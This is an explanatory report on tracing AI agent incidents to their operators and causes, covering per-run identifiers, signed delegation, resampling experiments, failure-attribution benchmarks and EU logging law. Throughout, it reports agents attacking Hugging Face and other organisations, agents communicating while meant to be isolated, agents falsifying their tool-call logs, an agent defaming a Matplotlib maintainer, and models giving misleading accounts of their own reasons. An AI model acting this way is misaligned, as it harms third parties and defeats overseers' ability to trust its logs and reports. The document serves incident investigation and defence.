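OpenAI let three outsiders examine those transcripts, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They estimated that the internal research model powered about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

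The agents signed their messages with names they had made up. According to Wijk and colleagues, the investigators saw the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

To check who had written what, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times as well.

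The transcripts were not fully reliable. Most lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's container had reset. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked the record of some tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different sets of runs. If they concern the same runs, they are hard to reconcile.

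The investigators' access had other limits:

- They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- They worked from data that OpenAI supplied. They could ask for more, and received it, but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the internal research model.
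- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so.
- They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and because it was one of the two models in the attack, they could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

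The totals of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good evidence of the attack's scale, but they are estimates. Anyone who wants more information than OpenAI chooses to share needs legal powers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In the Hugging Face case, the operator was a large company that kept records and came forward. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, had neither advantage. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib's code. As Willison (2026) recounts, Shambaugh recognised the proposal as AI-generated and closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

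Shambaugh could see the agent's account name, blog and public GitHub activity, but these did not identify its owner. A reader traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install, so the harness did not identify the owner either.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, because no person works like that. But an agent would show the same pattern if its owner had told it at the outset to hit back at anyone who rejected its work. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day when the account was active, but the agent was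 often replying to other people, so the times probably reflected their waking hours.

The agent's own account did not help identify its operator. The agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this instruction.

Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove the claim. The owner would send Shambaugh a unique key in a private message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which a false claimant could not do. The test shows who controls the account now, but not who wrote the agent's instructions in February or what they were.

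The operator did contact Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator rotated between several models. No single model vendor would have had a record of everything the agent did, so even a cooperative vendor might have been unable to say which model wrote the post. If the operator had stayed silent, Shambaugh would probably have needed a court order to trace them, starting with GitHub's records of the account.

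### An identifier for each agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues had proposed a remedy for this problem before either incident. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as every aircraft has its own registration. The identifier would lead to information about that instance, such as who is responsible for it and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects on others, for example by moving money or contacting people.

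An identifier for the model alone would be too coarse, because all the OpenAI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol would have shared it with millions of ordinary sessions. If each run had its own identifier, a victim could give it to the operator, who could then find the right log.

Someone also has to vouch for the number, as the agents on OpenAI's message board discovered. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began publishing public keys and signing their messages, and by the end of the day at least 19 had done so, sending 429 signed messages in total. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not which agent that was, because nothing outside the board linked the keys to agents. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

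### Signed delegation from a person

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, connect the agent to a person who vouches for it. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two existing standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another and give apps limited access to their data. Suppose the shop's agent has to order a replacement kettle from a wholesaler:

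1. The shop's manager logs in to the shop's identity service, which issues a signed token that identifies the manager.
2. The agent receives a token of its own. This contains the run number and can also give the model, the harness version and a contact address.
3. The manager issues a third signed token, which links the other two. It allows this run to spend up to £100 with this wholesaler until midnight.
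4. The harness sends the tokens with the order. The wholesaler checks the signatures, the limit and the expiry time, and would refuse an order for £140.
5. The wholesaler saves the run number with the order. If the wrong goods arrive, it can quote the number and the shop can look up the log.

The third token is also good evidence of what the shop authorised, because it records the limits and the manager issued it before the agent acted. But it can't cover everything the manager had in mind. For example, an agent could order £95 worth of teapots and stay within the token's limits when the manager wanted something else.

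### Separate credentials for each run

A company can give each agent run its own credential without waiting for anyone else. The harness requests a new credential at the start of each run, limited to the systems that the task needs, and the credential expires when the run ends. Any system that records the credential's identifier therefore records which run, and so which agent, made the request. When 1,200 agents share one credential, the same log entry could have come from any of them.

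The benefit disappears if a system also accepts requests with no login, as OpenAI's rebuilt software store did. The agents could still have posted anonymously, although OpenAI could have traced their earlier activity more easily.

### Signed web requests

Most websites will never have an account for every agent that visits them. A signature on the request itself can at least show who operates the agent. The method uses a standard for signing web messages that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, published in 2024:

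1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the harness signs the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time a few minutes later.
3. It attaches the signature and the address where the site can find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature fails on any other site, and soon expires on this one.
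5. The site stores the result with its record of the request.

The signature on a request identifies the operator but not the run, unless the harness also signs a run number. The private key should be kept in a separate program that signs requests for the agent, so that the agent can't copy it.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to turn this method into a common system for automated visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests that year. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how companies should identify agents, limit their authority and link their actions to a responsible person. It draws mainly on existing standards such as OAuth and concentrates on agents inside organisations, so it would help a company in OpenAI's position more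 than one in Hugging Face's.

The four remedies would have made different contributions to the two cases:

| Remedy | Hugging Face | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each run | Faster matching inside OpenAI, but the agents had no reason to show it to Hugging Face | A contact for Shambaugh, if the operator had registered the agent |
| Signed delegation | No valid token for Hugging Face's internal systems, so the access would have been plainly unauthorised | A person answerable for the account, if GitHub had required one |
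| Separate credentials | A link from many store requests to single runs | Little, since there was one agent with its own accounts |
| Signed requests | Little, because the agents sent traffic through other people's services | The operator's key on each request, if GitHub had required signatures |

### Anonymity

The last column depends on GitHub requiring identification, which would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Someone using an agent to research an illness, or to help publish evidence against an employer, might not want every site to learn their name.

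A site doesn't need the name to make an agent traceable. A registry or identity provider can keep the operator's name and give the site only a number, then reveal the name if a court orders it to. The number can also differ from site to site, which stops sites from comparing records to follow one person around. OpenID Connect already offers something similar for ordinary logins. One way to calculate the number is

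number = H(secret, site, run)

where H is a hash function and only the registry knows the secret. Two sites that see the same run get unrelated numbers. The registry can recalculate either of them and find the operator.

The registry would then hold a list of who runs which agents, and both thieves and governments might want it. This serious risk is a good reason to require identifiers only when an agent pays, publishes or changes something. Agents could still read public pages anonymously. Under this rule, the agent that attacked Shambaugh would have needed an identifier to post, but its operator could still have kept their name from the public.

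### Agents without identifiers

People who intend harm will not register their agents. OpenClaw runs on a home computer, whose owner can remove any identifier the software adds. The owner can also avoid the model vendors by using an open-weight model.

A site can give unidentified agents fewer powers, such as letting them read but not post. This works only if the site can tell agents from people, and an agent with its own accounts can pass for a person. Stricter checks on everyone would catch more agents but would also inconvenience more people. They could also shut out small developers if a few large companies decided whose keys to trust.

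Even so, identifiers would be useful for the many operators who aren't trying to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic both notified victims once they understood what their agents had done. Run numbers and separate credentials would have helped them understand sooner, shortening the part of the delay that came from not knowing. As more of these operators used identifiers, the absence of one would also become more informative.

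### Stolen credentials

An agent that steals someone's credential can act under that person's identity. Systems accept most tokens from whoever presents them, which is why the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens still worked. A safer kind of token is tied to a private key on the owner's machine, and the receiving system requires a new signature from that key each time the token is used, so someone who finds only the token in a public dataset cannot use it.

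This protection fails if the intruder controls the machine that holds the key. OpenAI's agents gained this control over at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, and from there they could have requested signatures like any legitimate program. Short expiry times limit how long stolen access lasts. Keeping keys in separate hardware prevents intruders from copying them, but not from using them while they control the machine.

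Run numbers let investigators detect the theft afterwards. Suppose the wholesaler has an order for 40 kettles under run 8841, but the shop's log of that run doesn't include it. If the log is complete, someone else used the shop's credential, and the shop should cancel that credential before examining its agent.

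## Finding the cause of an action

If the shop's log of a run contains a disputed order, the shop knows that its own agent placed it but may not know why. The log records which model, configuration and credential the agent used and the sequence of events, but an earlier event did not necessarily cause a later action.

Suppose the shop's system prompt allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and the shop has added a tool that gets delivery dates from the courier. In November a customer writes that a toaster "came last week" and has stopped working. It actually arrived in August. The agent tries to look up the date, but the shop has used up its queries for the day, so the courier returns an error. The harness passes the error to the model as a blank date. The model requests a refund of £64, which is under the £100 limit, and the payment company pays it.

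The log shows that the shop's agent made the refund, but the cause could be the customer's mistake, the courier's limit, the harness, the prompt or the model. Each would need a different fix.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt the methods that aviation investigators use to classify human error. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and match each to the evidence that could confirm it:

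| Group | What it covers | Main evidence | In the toaster refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, harness | System documentation, change logs, the harness's own logs | The harness turned an error into a blank, and the prompt has no rule for a missing date |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The user's request, everything the agent read, tool versions and errors | The courier's query limit, and the wrong date in the ticket |
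| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Recorded reasoning, outputs, tool calls and re-runs | The model treated the customer's date as confirmed |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean visible flaws in what an agent writes and does, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.

An incident often has causes in all three groups. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, and the system and contextual factors make it more likely. The boundaries between the groups are not always clear, so the researchers advise putting each factor in the group where it best helps someone find a fix.

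The shop can confirm the fault in its harness only if it kept both the courier's reply and the text the harness passed to the model. If it kept only that text, it would probably blame the courier for the blank date.

Outsiders usually lack this kind of evidence. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could suggest factors in every group, but they could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly would help only in the first case.

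### Locating the decisive step

The toaster run is short enough to read in a minute. The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package had 1,881 actions. The model settled on its plan at about action 67 and published the package around action 1,400, so an investigator who started from the harm would have had to work back through more than 1,300 actions.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition of the step to look for. Take a failed run and replace agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow from the correction. Then

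Δ(i, t) = 1 if the corrected run succeeds, and 0 if it still fails

An error with Δ = 1 is decisive. If a run has several, the earliest is the decisive step. In the toaster run, that step is the refund request, because asking the customer for proof of delivery would have prevented the loss. But the definition covers only the agents' own actions, so the harness's blank date and the courier's limit could never be the decisive step. The decisive step shows where to look for a cause, but the investigator still has to consider the other factors.

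Tracing a failure to its cause is hard for both people and language models. Zhang and colleagues had three specialists label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which took them 84 hours in total. The specialists were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the exact step.

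That was an early result, and newer methods do better. One difficulty is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of a wrong click at step 12, which led to an irrelevant page and then to a string of failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed attempts. Their own method adjusts for this:

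adjusted score of step i = S(i) + γB(i)

S(i) measures how unusual the step looks inside an open language model. B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each draws on step i, and γ sets how much B(i) counts. An ordinary-looking step can therefore score highly if unusual later steps depend on it. The method found the exact step in 47.6% of test runs from automatically designed systems and 34.5% of those from a hand-built one. *FALAT* (2026), which searches back through the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% and 29.1% on the same two collections.

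*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. They trained a small program to compare the steps of a failed run by their words and word fragments. It found the exact step 90.9% of the time on a collection called Who&When Pro, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of the time on two collections of natural failures.

The difference probably has much to do with how Who&When Pro was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers planted one error in each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the correct answer certain, but planting an error can leave clues to where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the recorded reasoning in one of the agent systems stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, even without reading it. Models trained on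 these answers scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training started at 56% to 59% and lost at most nine points.

Two of Duan and colleagues' checks raise the same doubt. Their program still found 86.8% of the planted errors after they masked the content words. On agent systems that were not in its training data, its overall accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always choosing the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends subtracting the score of the best such guessing rule from every published result.

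| Test collection | Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | Natural | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 34.5% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| CatchBench | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 37.5% |
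| AFTraj, natural failures only | Natural | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by Xu and Gao | 54.5% |

Accuracy in a real incident will probably be similar to the results for natural failures, which are too low to rely on a single answer but good enough for a shortlist. On CatchBench, the program's top three steps included the correct one 77.8% of the time, so an investigator could often find it by reading three steps instead of hundreds.

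*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that a log of only the agents' outputs often leaves the cause of an action ambiguous, and that adding their inputs largely resolves the ambiguity. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports a gain of up to 76.5% from adding inputs.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether changing a step makes a failed run succeed, instead of relying on labels, which depend on someone's judgement about which step mattered. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and correct stock records. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 recent models to choose one step in each run and supply a better action.

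The software restores the back office to its state before that step and checks that every earlier tool result comes out exactly as before. It makes the replacement, and the original agent carries on by itself five times. The software also does this with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a model would get credit for successes that were due to luck. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, though the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any of the models. A single diagnosis is also hard to reproduce. When asked twice, one model chose the same step only 74% of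 the time.

In one failed run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three attempts. Since both changes helped, a successful repair does not show that the step it changed was the only cause, or even the earliest one.

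### How resampling works

The same approach can test why an agent took a particular action. For the toaster refund, the shop would proceed like this:

1. It picks a point in the log just before the refund request and rebuilds everything the model had received by then.
2. It re-runs the model from that point 100 times without changes, using a dummy payment tool, and counts the refunds.
3. It changes one thing, in this case replacing the blank date with the true one, and re-runs the model another 100 times.
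4. It compares the two rates.

effect = P(action, original) − P(action, changed)

Suppose the model requests the refund in 62 of the 100 original runs and in 9 of the 100 with the true date. The effect is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53, or 53 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100) ≈ 0.11

The effect of the missing date is therefore probably between 42 and 64 points, which is clear evidence that it contributed.

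The shop also suspects an instruction in its system prompt to be generous with unhappy customers. It restores the blank date, removes the instruction and gets 54 refunds in 100 runs. The effect is 8 points with a margin of error of 14 points, so the instruction might matter a good deal or not at all. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 runs with the instruction and 740 without it.

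The refund occurred in 62% of the unchanged runs, so it was likely given what the model had received. If the rate had been 2%, the refund would have been a rare outcome, and no single change could have lowered the rate by more than two percentage points.

The result also depends on where the investigator starts resampling. If the model has already written a plan to pay, changing the evidence may have little effect, even if the same change made earlier would have prevented the plan. An investigator who has time should resample from several points.

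### Anthropic's resampling results

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applied this method to the models that had broken into real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic edited the transcript in three ways and counted how often the model went on to access the company's systems:

| Version of the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems |
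|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69% |
| With a record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| With a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| With a message from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made a large difference, but signs that the company was real made almost none, since the model had already written that it was real. Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading data, and the share of runs with more aggressive actions fell from 21% to 2%.

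The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If so, the notice had an effect of 46 points with a margin of error of about 18, which is still convincing. The two-point difference for the business record would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so realism could still have a moderate effect.

Mythos 5 responded differently when Anthropic resampled it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. With clearer signs of a real network, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those runs.

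A reminder of the permitted targets worked best when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had received, in 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder, and in none when there was no reminder. Investigators should therefore note where an instruction appeared in the prompt, as well as whether it was there.

The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic re-ran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. The model stopped every time when the sentence said that the situation was real, and never when it said that the situation was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%, which suggests that inserting any text can change the result. The fairest comparison for an edited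 transcript is therefore one with a neutral edit.

Another edit gave the internal model permission to abandon the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline, so the lack of such permission had probably contributed to the attack.

Re-runs can also use a different model. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of re-runs, while Claude Opus 5 always held back. But at a decision point in the internal model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Switching to a newer model would have helped in one incident but not in the other.

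All of these tests have limits. Once a re-run departs from the recording, the real tool results no longer apply, so Anthropic had another Claude model make up new ones. AI graders counted most of the outcomes. The transcripts also contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between versions more than the rates.

### The agent's own account

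Asking the agent why it acted takes much less work than running it hundreds of times, but its explanation can sound just as convincing when it is wrong. PocketOS's founder asked after the deletion, and the agent's written "confession" was new output, generated in reply to the question.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own models. In July it reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it admitted that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from the models' statements alone.

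By then it had compared Mythos 5's written reasoning with the judgments of separate copies of the model. The copies saw each tool result from the incident without the history of the run, and judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but the context of the run seems to have biased how it interpreted that evidence.

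The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question promised that its operators would not read the reply. In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 first said that it had permission to access the company's systems. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. An investigator who stopped after the first answer would often have recorded that the model had permission.

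Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence than a later explanation, because it was part of the text from which the model produced the action. The sentences Anthropic inserted into the internal model's reasoning show how strongly such text can steer what follows. But written reasoning can leave out things that affected the action and can mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

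Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

A model's stated reason for an action is worth testing by giving the model evidence against it and checking whether its behaviour changes. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was part of the exercise, and evidence to the contrary sharply reduced its attacks, so its stated reason held up fairly well. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, but strong evidence against this changed what it wrote far more than what it did. An unambiguous statement to the contrary did make it abandon its original route, but its stated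 reason cannot be the whole explanation.

### What can prevent a replay

Resampling requires the same model. Once a vendor retires a model and withdraws access, a deployer can only test its successor, which may behave differently. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and software environment as in the incident. A deployer that runs an open model can keep a copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

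Outside systems also change. The shop's courier limit resets overnight, so the same query would return a date the next morning. Using the recorded results avoids this problem up to the chosen point. After that, the shop needs simulated tools, because live ones could repeat the harm, for example by paying the refund another 62 times.

Gaps in the log can make a faithful re-run impossible. If the harness replaced part of the history with a summary and saved only the original text, the shop cannot rebuild what the model received. It could write a new summary, but it would then be testing a slightly different situation.

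The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the lowest randomness setting. Computers round numbers during calculations, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding.

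A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. This changes the result only slightly, but if two possible next words are almost tied, it can decide which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ, including its tool calls.

Engineers have shown that they can remove this variation. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at the lowest randomness setting and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

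Exact replay would be valuable for attribution, because if the recorded model and prompt reproduce the recorded tool call word for word, the log is very probably accurate. Customers of closed models can't arrange this themselves, since the vendor controls the servers. Exact replay also can't show how often the action would occur, because it gives the same result every time. To estimate that frequency, the investigator has to resample, letting the model's random choices vary, and can record the random numbers so that someone else can check each run.

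### When several causes combine

Suppose the shop also tests what happens when the ticket does not mention a date. It now has four sets of 100 runs:

| | Ticket gives the wrong date | Ticket gives no date |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's date is blank | 62 refunds | 6 refunds |
| Courier's date is correct | 9 refunds | 4 refunds |

Supplying the courier's date prevents 53 refunds, and removing the customer's date prevents 56. These add up to 109, although there were only 62 refunds to prevent. Most of the refunds required both causes and so are counted in both totals, which makes it arbitrary to call either one "the" cause.

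A standard way to divide the credit, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages each factor's effect with and without the other. The blank date adds 53 refunds when the ticket gives the wrong date and 2 when it gives no date, an average of 27.5. The customer's date adds 56 when the courier's is blank and 5 when it is correct, an average of 30.5. The two shares add up to 58, the difference between 62 and 4. Canale and Soulis describe a method called Causal Agent Replay that divides credit between the steps of a run in this way, though its developer has validated it only on synthetic models. The division is consistent, but it is a convention and does not show who was at fault.

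Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If the agent's memory contained a note with the same wrong date as the customer's claim, removing either one would leave the other in place and prevent few refunds. The shop might then wrongly rule out both. It would have to remove them together to see the effect.

Developers face the same difficulty when they look for causes in training. Ezell and colleagues recount that, after an update made GPT-4o too agreeable, OpenAI concluded that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also trained another version from a checkpoint midway through training, with more exercises that taught it to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for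 biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint both came from. This supports Anthropic's view that leaving out such exercises contributed, but it doesn't explain where the tendency came from.

The incident also depended on the open internet connection and the misleading prompt. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but that does not make the model's conduct acceptable.

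The shop can't stop customers from misremembering dates, and it may not be able to raise the courier's limit, but it can make the harness hold any refund that has no confirmed delivery date. The harness is therefore the best place to make a fix, even though the customer's date received slightly more of the credit.

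## Who must keep records and who may see them

The shop could trace the toaster refund only if it had kept the courier's reply and the text its model received. No AI law requires it to keep either. As of December 2026, the strictest record-keeping rules for AI cover only certain uses and have not taken effect. Most official advice on agents is voluntary, so what a company keeps depends largely on its own choices and contracts.

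### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only high-risk systems. This legal category includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use.
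- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 gives the deployer the same six-month duty for the logs it controls.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. Anthropic found its fourth incident seven months after the run, so a company that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed would have missed a similar case.

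Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For other systems it does not mention prompts, tool calls or approvals, so a log could arguably meet the legal minimum without explaining a bad decision. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

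None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change their wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the same law, explains that standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was harder than expected.

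| Agent | Do the logging rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| The shop's refund agent | No |
| A coding agent like the one at PocketOS | No |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 |
| An agent that assesses people for loans | Yes, from December 2027 |
| An agent that controls a safety function in a lift | Probably, from August 2028 |

People will argue over which borderline systems count as high-risk. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this question. The Commission may also limit the logging duties for some regulated products if product law already protects people equally well.

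Systems already on the market are exempt, generally until someone significantly changes their design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the amendments clarify this exemption. It is hard to apply to agents because their prompts, tools and models change so often. A vendor that claims the exemption will need a lineage record showing what it was selling on the relevant date and what it has changed since.

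### Reporting incidents and sharing information

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner in the worst cases. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A provider that rewrites its system's prompt before reporting a serious incident could therefore destroy evidence and break the law.

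Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The amendments postponed the main rules for those systems, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a code of practice that commits them to keeping incident records for at least five years. How far the Act applies to laboratories is less clear. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exemption covers an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

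Article 25 sets out duties when one company adapts another's AI system. If a recruitment firm buys a customer-support agent and adapts it to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then give the firm technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors will probably add this to their terms.

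The amended article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A recruitment firm could use this rule to ask for the model's version history, which a vendor might otherwise treat as confidential.

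### Guidance on agents, and the older rules for banks

Outside the AI Act, most official documents about agents are advisory. Cyber agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in 2024, which covers AI systems in general. Singapore's government issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, alongside its concept paper on agent identity.

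In 2011 US regulators told banks to hold vendors' models to much the same standard as their own. A bank was supposed to get evidence of how the vendor had built and tested the model, record and justify its own adjustments, monitor the results, and plan for the day the vendor withdrew it. The regulators had in mind models that estimate prices and losses, but a company renting an agent could use the same list. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has had its own principles for banks' models since 2024. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers the technology that financial firms buy.

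| Document | Records it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | Tamper-evident logs that link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them | No, it is a proposal for discussion |
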